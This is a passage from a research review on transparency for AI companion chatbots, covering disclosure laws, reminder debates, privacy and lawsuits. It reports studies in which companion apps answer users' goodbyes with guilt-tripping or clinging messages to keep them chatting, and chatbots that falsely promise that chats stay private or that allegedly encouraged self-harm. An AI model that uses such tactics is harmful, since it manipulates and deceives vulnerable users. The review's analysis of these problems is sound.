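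Seeing the chatbot's estimates of them both raised and lowered participants' trust. Ten participants linked their trust to the estimates' accuracy, and people tended to trust the chatbot more when the estimates were right. Participants could also change the estimates, and some discovered stereotyped answers this way. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and was sad that the best settings did not match who she was. This gave her good reason to trust the chatbot less. Six participants thought the chatbot's picture of them partly resembled how people size each other up, which made it seem more like a person to them, and one found this resemblance reassuring.

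Asking for advice on an outfit reveals much less than months of confiding in a chatbot. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to examine conclusions drawn from their chat histories. A language model first extracted facts from a user's messages, then inferred things the user had never stated about their personality, relationships, goals and other matters. Participants could trace each inference back to the messages behind it. The method shows what a model could infer from the conversations, but not what ChatGPT had inferred or stored.

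The 18 participants rated 215 inferences and judged most of them accurate. On average they felt much more interested (4.33 out of 5) than upset (1.67) or afraid (1.72), but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The inferences that made people least comfortable were both intrusive and surprising, a combination that Monteiro and colleagues call the "creepy corner".

| Type of inference | Number | Average comfort (1–5) |
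|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One participant was shocked to read that she might be socially isolated. She did not say it was wrong, but had not expected the system to infer it from her conversations. An inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and demanding coursework upset another participant. It brought back memories of that time and made her realise how much she had told OpenAI.

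People also cared who would use the inferences. Their average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 with the company that runs the chatbot, 2.58 with advertisers, and 2.34 with outside services that might act on the information. The woman with the evening chatbot might accept it inferring that she is lonely, but still object strongly if an advertiser learned this. An interface that showed her the inference but not who else could use it would omit something she has good reason to want to know.

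### Does seeing the workings weaken attachment?

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, which companies often keep secret and which can specify a chatbot's personality. Participants overwhelmingly wanted more transparency, but some worried that learning about a chatbot's designed persona might break the illusion of the interaction. The survey recorded what people thought would happen, so it can't establish whether reading the prompt would change how they feel.

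Experiments with children give more direct evidence, because they measured how close children felt to a humanoid robot called Nao. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) studied 144 children aged 8 and 9. Children in the transparent condition saw the robot as less human and trusted it less, but did not feel significantly less close to it. In another experiment, with 276 children aged 8 to 10, the robot itself explained that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Children who heard this trusted the robot less and also felt less close to it, and a reduced tendency to see it as human accounted for at least part of both effects. The larger sample may have revealed an effect that the smaller one missed.

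The experiment with 276 children is the best support here for Wortham and Theodorou's hypothesis, because closeness fell as the children attributed less humanity to the robot. But these children learned what the robot lacked, not how it worked. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne came closer to showing the workings in an experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10. A person operated the robot, and only some of the children could see this. Those who could saw the robot as less autonomous and less human, but their closeness and trust did not change significantly. Children can apparently learn that a person is controlling a robot and still feel close to it, at least during a single meeting.

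First impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide to lasting attachment. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) gave people who already had AI companions a new chatbot to use and questioned them four times, a week apart. Their perceptions of the new chatbot changed significantly from week to week. Their answers about it were often closest in the first week to what they had said about their own companions, so a researcher who stopped then could have mistaken an early impression for a stable one.

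*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. People with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to attribute human mental properties to the chatbot, and people who did so more were more likely to report that the chatbot affected their relationships with family and friends. If transparency did reduce anthropomorphism over weeks, it might therefore matter most for people who strongly want company. But neither of these longer studies varied how much of the chatbot's workings people could see, so they cannot show whether transparency has this effect.

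The evidence does not show that seeing a machine's workings generally weakens attachment. In these experiments, brief displays did not detectably reduce adults' willingness to talk to a chatbot, and sometimes made a machine seem more like a thinking being. What people learn probably matters more than whether they can see the workings. In one of the experiments with children, being told that a robot has no human feelings reduced closeness to it. Some users understandably trusted a chatbot less after finding that it gave worse answers to women.

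Studying lasting attachment would require people who already have a companion and would miss it. Researchers could randomly give some of them an accurate display of its workings for several months, give others invented "thinking" like that in Cox and colleagues' experiment, and leave the rest with the ordinary chatbot. Without the invented display for comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether a warm reaction to the accurate one came from its friendly wording or from the pause before each reply. They would also have to check that people understood the accurate display, since the hypothesis predicts a loss only if they do. Until someone runs an experiment like this, a company that hides a companion's workings to protect its users' attachment is guessing that disclosure would weaken it.

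## Does it help to remind people that a companion is a machine?

A company that doesn't show users how its companion works still has to decide how often to tell them that the companion is a machine. It can tell them once at the start of a conversation, label every message, or interrupt long conversations with reminders, as New York has required since November 2025.

A notice at the start of a conversation can correct a user's mistaken belief that a person is replying. A label on each message appears just as users read the words meant to comfort them. Three hours into a conversation, most users already know they are talking to a machine, so a reminder can work only by bringing that fact back to mind. Most of the experiments have tested labels, although the dispute is mainly about reminders.

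### What a label does to comforting words

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, each attributed to a human or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a human had written them. They rated a supposedly human reply lower if they believed the human had used AI.

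Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, measured how much an AI label changes people's ratings of medical advice. Across two experiments, 2,280 people read the same answers to medical questions, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. In the first experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28. These effects are small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the doctor label would give the higher empathy rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if labels made no difference. The drop in ratings was no smaller when the label said a doctor had worked with the AI.

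Those experiments held the text constant, but in practice an AI often writes a more comforting reply than a person does. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied the writer and the label separately. People felt more heard when an AI wrote the reply but less heard when the reply was labelled as AI, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people who saw accurate labels felt equally heard by humans and by AI.

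Ovsyannikova and colleagues' 556 participants preferred the AI's replies to human ones even when the labels were accurate, and even when the human replies came from crisis line volunteers. But they were judging replies to other people's experiences, and someone in trouble might care more about who is answering.

People also tend to choose humans when they can. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had people imagine situations such as a father's sudden death and then pick a reply from one of two accurately labeled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI". In the three experiments that used imagined situations, participants picked the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. The difference in ratings was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, where undergraduates had written the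 human replies, and about 0.2 points in the third, where crisis responders or people selected for their empathy had written them.

Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so the ratings may not apply to people who get a machine's sympathy without asking for it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) states in its title that they do not apply.

### Is the loss one of comfort or of a false belief?

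In the nine studies, people who saw the "human" label wrongly thought that someone had read about their trouble and cared. Their extra comfort was real, but it depended on that belief, and the researchers could produce it only by misleading them. The AI label also lowered ratings mainly for replies that stressed shared feeling and care, which imply the most about the writer. A rating of empathy is partly a judgement of the writer, so people who lower it on learning that a program wrote the reply may simply be better informed.

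Whether this comfort is worth protecting depends on what makes empathy valuable. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that empathy's value does not depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child recognises it. By the same reasoning, believing that a program cares does not supply the missing care.

The lower reliability ratings that Reis and colleagues found are harder to defend. ChatGPT had drafted the medical answers and a doctor had edited and checked them, so "doctor working with AI" was the accurate label. People who saw that label trusted the advice less than people who thought a doctor had written it alone. In the second experiment they were also less willing to follow it, so the label may have kept them from using sound advice.

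The results of the label experiments don't transfer easily to the woman who talks to a chatbot every evening. The experiments compare people who think a human replied with people who think a machine did, and she has known the chatbot is a machine since she installed the app. She may still falsely believe that it feels something for her, but a reminder that it isn't human does not directly contradict that belief.

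### The case against required reminders

In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that required reminders may be useless or harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their article as an opinion paper. The article draws on other research and does not report a trial of reminders.

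They argue first that users already know a companion is a machine. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius says the pair's earlier study found people forming long friendships and romances with the companion chatbot Replika while fully aware of what it was. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports much the same of teenagers, who knew a companion was artificial but still felt guilt, grief or distress. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot can't care for you and feeling connected to it anyway.

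However, some people don't realize they are talking to a machine. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI’s Perception as Human*, 31 of 92 people who had used a health chatbot called HeartBot thought they had been talking to a human. HeartBot was not a companion that people had sought out, but the result is a reason to keep the notice at the start.

Their second argument is that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. It won't judge them or gossip about them at school. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. The reminder could also encourage people to reveal more to a company that, as Campos-Castillo points out in Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, does not owe them a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality.

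The third argument concerns people who have nobody else. Some users are comforted by a chatbot but saddened that it is artificial, and a reminder might deepen that sadness just when they have turned to the chatbot for support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. Laestadius also recalls Replika users who were deeply distressed when their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. This is indirect evidence, because erratic behavior is different from a short notice.

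The first argument is hard to reconcile with the other two. If reminders have no effect because users already know the companion is a machine, they can't hurt anyone either. But if bringing that fact to mind can hurt users, it might also loosen their attachment. The paper therefore better supports testing reminders before requiring them than predicting that they will fail.

### The case for reminders

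Supporters of reminders can accept that users already know a companion is a machine. The New York lawmaker Alex Bores, quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argued that people gradually start treating an AI as human despite knowing what it is, and that a reminder interrupts this process. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in such notices.

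*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of companion users, recommends also telling users explicitly that a chatbot has no feelings and can't replace human care. The experiments with children and a robot give this some support, because the children felt less close to the robot after it explained that it lacked human psychological capacities.

The two sides disagree most about timing. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, suggests reminders during emotionally charged exchanges. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) asks lawmakers to consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, which could balance transparency against the benefits of a companion's human-like manner. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do the most harm in these same conversations.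 Both sides could be right if a reminder weakens an attachment by making the user unhappy.

No experiment described here has compared reminder schedules or wordings among people who use companions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested a notice that stayed on screen. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card beforehand and a permanent banner, both saying that AI generated the content. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

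| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| That it is an AI | 13.1 points |
| That it is an AI, what it wants and how it will argue | 6.3 points |

Telling people that the chatbot was an AI also made practically no difference to how warmly they felt towards it, probably because 98 to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no notice, knew they had talked to an AI. When people were told the chatbot's purpose, which was new to them, they rated it about five points colder out of 100. A few minutes of talking about public policy is a poor model of months of companionship, and nobody in the study had become attached to the chatbot. Even so, the result suggests that a reminder will have more effect if it tells users something they don't already know.

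### What the law requires

The main rules on disclosure in December 2026 are:

| Law | What it covers | When notice is due | Minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Companions that remember users, ask unprompted about their emotions and sustain a personal dialogue | At the start, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | Same notices; further rules from January 2027 | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
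| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | When a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human | Notice in every case, with a reminder at least every three hours | Lawsuits by people harmed |
| Maine, 2025 law | Chatbots that deal with consumers | When a reasonable consumer could be deceived | No separate schedule | State consumer protection law |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact directly with people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | No separate schedule | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

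The notice required by the New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) only has to say that the user is not communicating with a human. The enacted text does not require a statement that the companion can't feel human emotion. Higley's interview attributes that requirement to the law, but the wording comes from a separate New York State Senate bill. The law exempts customer service systems and those that a company designs and markets mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

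Suppose the woman with the evening chatbot lives in New York and talks to it for forty minutes a night. She sees one notice when she begins and never reaches the three-hour reminder. Most people under the law probably see just one notice a day, and only unusually long conversations trigger the reminders that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

A user in Europe might see no notice. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, but not when this would be obvious to a reasonable person. Frei and Sparzynski point out that this exception could cover the companions people are most attached to, since their users often designed the character themselves. The exception makes sense if the only aim is to prevent impersonation, but it does nothing about dependence.

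For children, lawmakers are moving from notices to limits on what a companion may do. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) covers nearly any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation with someone under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character. It also bans flattery, claims of a personal relationship, and the use of personal matters the child mentioned in an earlier session. Companies must check users' ages, and each violation can cost up to $25,000. Under the law, a companion may not tell a child that it missed them, even with a notice that it is a machine, though it may still say this to an adult.

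The ban's breadth could cause problems. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says that several categories are loosely worded or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. A new California law from September 2026 instead requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

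State officials can also act without a rule about reminders. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults.

### What a trial would have to measure

A trial would need people who already have a companion, including people who are isolated. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. An average over all users could hide harm to this group.

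Everyone in the trial would see a notice at the start. Researchers would then randomly assign people to no further reminders, reminders that the companion isn't human, or reminders that it has no feelings. They would send some reminders at fixed intervals and others only during emotional conversations. Another group should get a message of the same length that only suggests a break. Because Bores's argument is about interruption, researchers would need this group to tell whether the pause or the reminder made the difference.

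The trial should run for weeks or months and record loneliness, dependence on the companion, time spent with other people and how much users confide. Researchers should also ask users how comforted they feel and what they believe about the companion, such as whether it misses them. If comfort falls only among people who stop believing that it misses them, the reminder has removed comfort that depended on a false belief. If comfort falls among people whose beliefs were accurate all along, the reminder has hurt them without correcting anything.

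Serious distress is the hardest outcome to study because it is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. If reminders doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, that would be about 2,300 people per group. A doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week randomised study with 296 students, which is far too small for this purpose. Fortune (2026) reports a four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults, which would be large enough for the more common harm but not for the rarer one.

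Such a trial would also need rules for stopping early and for getting help to participants in crisis. Laestadius doubts that researchers could easily get ethical approval to study people in that state. The chatbot companies already hold much of the relevant data, and Laestadius wants them to share it with outside researchers and commit in advance to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

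## What can an opaque companion hide from the person who relies on it?

New York requires companion apps to remind users that they are talking to a machine, but that reminder leaves out most of what the company knows. A woman who talks to a chatbot every evening sees a character that asks about her day and seems sorry when she leaves. The company can see how long she stays, how often she comes back, what she pays and everything she has typed. It also knows what it trained the model to do, though not always what the model learned. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that many companion apps rely on advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which bring in more money when people use the app for longer. The company therefore has a reason to make it harder for her to leave, and she can't see whether it is doing so.

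A bank also knows things its applicants don't, but people can often notice when a tool fails. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that the threshold for over-reliance on a tool is fairly clear because it depends on a wrong output, but emotional support has no equivalent of a wrong answer. They therefore look for signs that reliance has become compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. These signs build up over many conversations, each of which may look harmless. Tools can also fail invisibly, as the network that rated asthma patients as low-risk did. But a hospital can eventually compare a tool's ratings with what happens to patients, while the woman has no outcome against which to check the chatbot's affection.

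### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2% of conversations across three collections. In some of those collections, more than half of the longest conversations included one. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can still reply before they do.

The researchers audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a standard goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation,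 had none.

To measure the effect of such replies, they had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye in a message. Each person received a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, or in a differently worded neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

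| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Offers "one more thing" before the user goes | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
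| Says it needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Another 3% of the manipulative replies in the audit ignored the goodbye altogether, and some replies combined tactics.

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but the researchers traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one person whom the chatbot had "grabbed" and who suggested talking again after eight that evening.

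The reply that promised one more thing kept people on the app longest and did not make them significantly more likely to want to abandon it. De Freitas and colleagues worry that people don't notice such subtle tactics, though participants in their own study rated this reply as more manipulative than the neutral one. They apparently noticed the tactic and didn't hold it against the company.

The effect was brief, at most about 80 extra seconds, and the paid participants had no history with the chatbot. Someone who has confided in a companion for months may react differently. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, predicts a stronger reaction. A companion that says "I exist solely for you" appeals to the user's wish to look after someone, so a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a character that seems to need them. The prediction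 is plausible but untested. Guilt explained none of the effect in the 15-minute conversations, perhaps because participants hadn't had time to feel responsible for the chatbot.

The audit also could not establish why the apps replied this way. Developers might have prompted the apps to be clingy, or training for engagement might have made them clingy unintentionally. De Freitas and colleagues don't know which, or whether the designers are aware of how often it happens. On Character.AI, where users can talk to characters made by other users, a character's creator could also be responsible. The person trying to leave sees the same words whatever the cause. Flourish shows that a companion can do without these replies, but one app is not enough evidence that its business model made the difference.

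### A setting that leaves no trace

A developer can also change how much a companion seeks a relationship without adding a word to its instructions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. They trained a *steering vector*, which is a direction in the model's activations like the persona vectors described earlier, but for behaviour such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things and showing an interest in the user. As the model produced its replies, they changed its activations **h** to

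**h**′ = **h** + λ**v**,

where **v** is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. At +1 it seeks a relationship most strongly, and at −1 it is at its coldest and most formal.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations.

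Participants could not have found the setting by reading their chats. The model had no hidden instruction for them to extract, and the researchers chose steering partly because users can't easily override it by telling the chatbot to behave differently. Each person also saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. Some of their impressions were wrong. Among people whose chatbot had no access to earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version still rated it 13 points more personalised, out of 100, than others did.

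Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, λ = 0.5, and was lower at the maximum, perhaps because people found so much warmth from a machine off-putting. One measure of attachment, how sad people felt when conversations ended, was about 6 points higher out of 100 with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones. This sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

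Meanwhile, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They also felt less understood over the weeks. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their attachment grew while their liking declined. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. These trends in questionnaire answers aren't diagnoses, but a user might not notice such changes from day to day.

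Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which capture a relationship-seeking model's appeal before it fades. A company could therefore produce a model that encourages attachment without intending to. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models, mostly general-purpose, released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at about λ = 0.28, more than halfway from the default to the setting that produced the most attachment. A third of the trial's participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, most of them with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

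### Attachment without much benefit

The hidden setting would be less troubling if attachment came with better lives, but Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking on social health, a measure that combines loneliness and social connection. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations (uncertainty range −0.02 to 0.10), so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

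This null result is somewhat reassuring because it doesn't support the fear that a month with a warm chatbot makes the average person lonelier. But the trial compared warmer with colder chatbots, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to go without one. The conversations were also short, whereas Character.AI's customers spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

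Other evidence is mixed. De Freitas's review cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without one. In another study, texting a randomly chosen student relieved loneliness more than texting a chatbot. A four-week trial and a year-long survey raise the worry that companions replace human contact, but neither included a comparison group without AI.

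An average near zero can also hide people who do badly. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one behaviour associated with emotional over-reliance in 63.2% of the conversations, and evidence of harm in 10.5%. People who donate their chats may not be typical, and the study can't establish that the reliance caused the harm. But the behaviour was much more common than visible harm, so an alarm triggered by every instance would go off far too often.

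The user's impressions are a poor guide to whether a chatbot is helping. Participants in the trial felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this effect also faded and did not lead to better health. If the woman judges her chatbot by how she feels when she closes the app, she may conclude that it is helping even if it is making no difference.

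### What the companion learns, and who can read it

A companion also collects what its user tells it. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan et al., 2025) distinguishes weak access, in which a system acquires personal information, from strong access, in which someone perceives or understands it. The company has weak access when its server stores a user's account of her marriage, and an employee who reads the file has strong access. The paper leaves open whether an AI system might one day have strong access itself.

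Their framework also draws on the idea that every social setting has rules about where information may go. A patient expects a doctor not to repeat her symptoms to a stranger. A companion imitates a confidant, so its user may expect a friend's discretion, but the rules that apply are in the company's privacy policy. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations*, add that a companion, unlike a friend on a messaging service, can't be separated from the system that collects the data. The 15 users they interviewed knew this and held some things back, but many felt uncertain or powerless about what the company did with the rest. In *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026), one user asks which conversations developers and support staff can read, and what protects those conversations beyond standard confidentiality agreements.

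Register and colleagues think human-like features lead people to disclose more, though they call their predictions tentative because some people find such machines uncomfortable and say less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking raised people's comfort with sharing personal information by only about 2.5 points. Average comfort was already 68 out of 100 across all the versions, including the cold ones. A company can therefore collect intimate records without manipulating people to get them.

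The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that its models, training data and users' private conversations are on offer for sale or licence. When two consumer groups tested the service, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, quoted another chatbot telling users it would share nothing without their permission, and called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". The company argues that the policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

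Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that an anonymous bidder has offered $10 million for the platform and nearly all of its consumer data, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. That is less than 50 cents per account. Forty-two attorneys general have objected, and the court has ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

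The chatbots' promises were worthless because a character doesn't control the database. A model writes a plausible reply to a question about privacy whether or not it matches the company's policy. Users therefore have to find out from the company who can read their conversations. They also need to know what would happen if the company changed owners.

Deleting the conversations might not be enough either. Register and colleagues note that information is hard to remove from a neural network that was trained on it. Jones wants the court to pause sales of both the models and the data until it can establish how the company built the models.

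### What lawsuits and inquiries have brought out

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that the app had caused her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to die by suicide. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not legally a product. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of the court dockets (Moen, 2026), a federal judge let most of the claims go forward in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

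The ruling allowed the case to move to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's internal records. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia's family ended the case in October. The docket doesn't give the terms. Three other families' suits against the company also ended in settlements that month. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The settlements may have served the families well, but there was no public trial, which could have tested the company's records and established whether the app's design contributed to the death.

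Kentucky also sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case by a state. Kentucky alleges, according to The Record, that the company concealed its use of children's data to improve the underlying model and earn subscription revenue. The Texas Attorney General has announced investigations of Character.AI and fourteen other companies over minors' privacy and safety. Makers of general-purpose assistants now face similar claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

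Some of Kentucky's evidence stayed out of public view for months. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes an unredacted version of the complaint, which details conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi tried to reproduce this behaviour and couldn't, and notes that the company has since added safety measures. Outsiders can't learn what a companion wrote last year by testing it today. They would need the stored conversations, so the records that threaten users' privacy may also be the only evidence of what happened to them. Destroying all of these records before a sale would protect millions of people but could leave some unable to prove a claim.

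Conversation logs show what a chatbot wrote, but not whether a developer asked for it, whether training rewarded it, or whether anyone at the company knew. Answering those questions requires prompts, training records, internal experiments and staff messages, all of which the company holds.

### What the user needs and what an auditor could hold

The woman needs the facts that would change what she types, pays or expects. These include who can read her conversations, whether the company trains models on them, what would happen to them if the company were sold, and whether the company rewards its model for keeping her talking. She can't tell that from the chatbot's manner, and people who designed their own supportive chatbots expected less flattery than the models' internal activations predicted. She also needs warning before the company changes the companion's personality. De Freitas reports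 that Replika users showed signs of grief after the company removed an erotic roleplay feature, and that they expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about.

Some hidden facts would mean little to a user in raw form. She couldn't interpret a steering strength of 0.28, or learn from her own few goodbyes how often an app manipulates people who are leaving. An outside auditor could open hundreds of new accounts, as De Freitas and colleagues did on some apps, and compare the replies with the company's prompts and training rewards. With access to internal records, the auditor could also check whether the company had tested how long its farewell messages kept people in the app, and which employees had opened users' chats. The auditor could keep the details confidential and publish the findings in plain words.

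Such an audit can be done without strangers reading her private conversations. Nguyen and colleagues analysed donated chats with open-source models on their own machines to avoid sending them to outside companies. The models detected 12 of 14 behaviours associated with over-reliance satisfactorily in at least one configuration, though the results are uncertain for behaviours that only a few users showed. An auditor could run similar software inside the company and take away only the totals.

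The woman can't learn from totals whether she is among the users whose attachment is growing while their enjoyment declines. The company could look for that pattern in her history, but it would have to search her most private conversations, and it earns more if she stays. It should therefore check only if she asks, using a method that an auditor has tested.

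## How should a designer decide what to show, to whom and when?

A designer usually has to choose what a system will show before anyone knows how it will fail. Its users also need different information. A loan officer needs to know when to doubt a score, but the same detail might help a fraudster. The woman who talks to a chatbot in the evenings needs to know who can read her conversations, though she may not want a chart of activations beside every reply. Each of the four main ways to make this choice handles some cases badly.

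### Four ways of weighing

A designer can treat transparency purely as a means to an end. She asks what each person has to do, such as catch a wrong diagnosis or contest a refusal, and shows whatever helps them do it. Krishnan's argument about interpretability and Weller's list of purposes both suggest this approach, which discourages designers from displaying things nobody can use. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, cite a study in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered technical inputs such as sensor readings, although a developer needs those readings to fix the robot.

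But somebody has to pick the goal, and a company that wants its companion to keep people subscribed will show them whatever makes them stay. Designers also can't foresee every use. Rudin's team found errors in its records of New York's electrical grid by reading its models. A designer who showed only what served a known goal could miss such discoveries.

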